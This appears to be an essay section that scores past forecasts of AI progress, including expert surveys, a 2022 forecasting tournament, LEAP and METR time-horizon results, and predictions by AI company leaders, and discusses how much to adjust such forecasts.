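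The predictions varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Predictions most often put AI 16 to 25 years away, as 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones did. That range suits predictors because it is near enough to make their work sound relevant but too far off for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala found much the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed. They rejected the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

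Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. AI Impacts later reported an error behind that comparison, so the conclusion deserves little weight. Their reason for expecting poor forecasts is more convincing. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait that long to find out.

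AI Impacts found that public predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions. Predictions from before 1980 looked more optimistic, but answers to a larger survey from that period did not. People who volunteer a prediction in public may be more optimistic than people who answer a questionnaire.

Recent medians still fall in the popular range. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 was 24 years away, as was LEAP's median of 2050 in 2026. This is a reason to doubt that either group calculated its answer from evidence about AI, though it may be a coincidence, since the targets differ and the 2022 survey's median was much further away.

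### Scores since 2022

Forecasts about particular tests are much easier to score. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers, including four about AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
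|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the questions, individuals did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the rule either.

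Forecasters in a survey about 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the result was 20 points above the forecast.

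Progress then outpaced the LEAP panel's forecast within weeks. When the panel's eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task an AI could complete with 80% reliability was one that takes a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, that was almost 90% of the progress the experts had expected in eight months. They also didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. If Naam's indirect estimate for September 2026 is right, it has already passed that mark.

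When Todd scored forecasts for the past 18 months, he included his own, which also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. He was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks.

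Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast a number halfway between the old and new trends in case the speed-up didn't last. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks tiny. Adding two more points in each of the next four periods gives a forecast of 12%, while doubling the score in each period gives 64%.

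Cotra made a similar mistake about time horizons. On 14 January 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that the trend had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

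No AI system had yet passed 24 hours, and Cotra did not trust the exact figure of 12. But by 5 March she no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress, and she raised her end-of-year estimate to over 100 hours. Trend estimates for late 2026 range from about 80 hours to more than 130, which suggests that her revision was about right.

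Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, according to Todd, the median researcher thought that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, a set of famous open questions, until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. The forecasts of LEAP's experts were also too late, though by less. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027.

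### Forecasts that came too early

Some forecasts were too optimistic, and many of the best-known ones came from people who run AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Four had failed:

- Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
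- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training new ones.

The one successful prediction, that AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, came from a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance.

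One success in five is weak evidence about optimists in general, because the Ledger picks the most prominent predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts. Its verdict on Hinton rests on the number of American radiologists, which rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that hospitals still needed radiologists, but not whether software could read scans better than they could.

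A failed forecast can also be far closer to the truth than a cautious one. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, marks this as false. A later AI model solved such a problem about nine months after his deadline, while the median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late.

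In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project compared events with their scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, developments that take two years in the scenario would take two years and eight months.

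### How much to correct a forecast

One way to use this record is to divide the time something took by the time the forecaster expected. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, proto-AGI, 2011 | 8 years | 10.4 years (Gato) or 13.2 (Gemini Robotics) | 1.3 or 1.65 |
| AI 2027, measurable progress | | | 1.3 to 1.5 |
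| Company leaders, by Todd's rule of thumb | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 3 |
| Todd, FrontierMath nearly solved, 2025 | About 5 years | About 1 year | About 0.2 |
| Researchers, a Millennium-type problem, 2024 | 29 years | 1.8 years | 0.06 |

These ratios differ too much to support a single correction for all forecasters. LEAP forecasts a 24-year wait for AGI as it defines it. Multiplying that wait by 0.06 gives an arrival date of late 2027, multiplying by 0.2 gives early 2031, and multiplying by 1.3 gives 2057.

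The table is also biased because, by 2026, a forecast for 2054 can be proved too late but not too early, while a forecast for 2025 can already be proved too early. So among forecasts settled so far, long ones tend to look too cautious and short ones too bold, even if neither kind is worse overall. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date avoid this problem, because the result can land on either side. Most of those in the tournament and in LEAP were too low for AI, so forecasters did underestimate it.

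For forecasts of a measurable skill one or two years ahead, the record justifies extending the recent trend without averaging it with an older, slower one. It also justifies moving experts' dates earlier. AI companies' timelines need to be longer, perhaps by a third to a half for a carefully stated forecast and by more for a remark in an interview.

Superforecasters' predictions may no longer need the largest correction, because they have already revised them, and applying their full error from 2022 would correct the same mistake twice. In the 2022 tournament they were far more cautious about AI than the experts. In LEAP's 2026 round, their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters had raised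 their estimate of AI's impact over the previous nine months by about twice as much as the experts had.

It is much less clear that forecasters' errors on benchmarks carry over to a loosely defined target like AGI. A benchmark has fixed questions and an agreed way to mark them, so companies can train for it and everyone can see when they succeed. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every desk job, so the date depends on when AI can do the hardest one. Fast progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how long that will take.

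Broader forecasts have scored differently. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct and estimates that AI could do perhaps one of the tasks. AI beat the forecasts on OSWorld and Cybench that same year.

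There is also little evidence that people who forecast well in the short run have better views about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about risks by 2100, so it did not help identify whose long-run views to trust. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They add that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

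The right correction to a proto-AGI forecast depends on how proto-AGI is described. Current AI already meets Legg's 2011 description, so there is no remaining wait to correct. If proto-AGI means weakly general AI, a correction for faster progress applies to only part of the Metaculus forecast, because the rest is the time until somebody runs the tests.

Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which was two to three years away at the time, and his record is at least relevant to that forecast. If he is as far off as he was about the proto-AGI, the date moves to between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. That correction is based on a single miss, and nobody can yet score his main prediction, which is for human-level AI.
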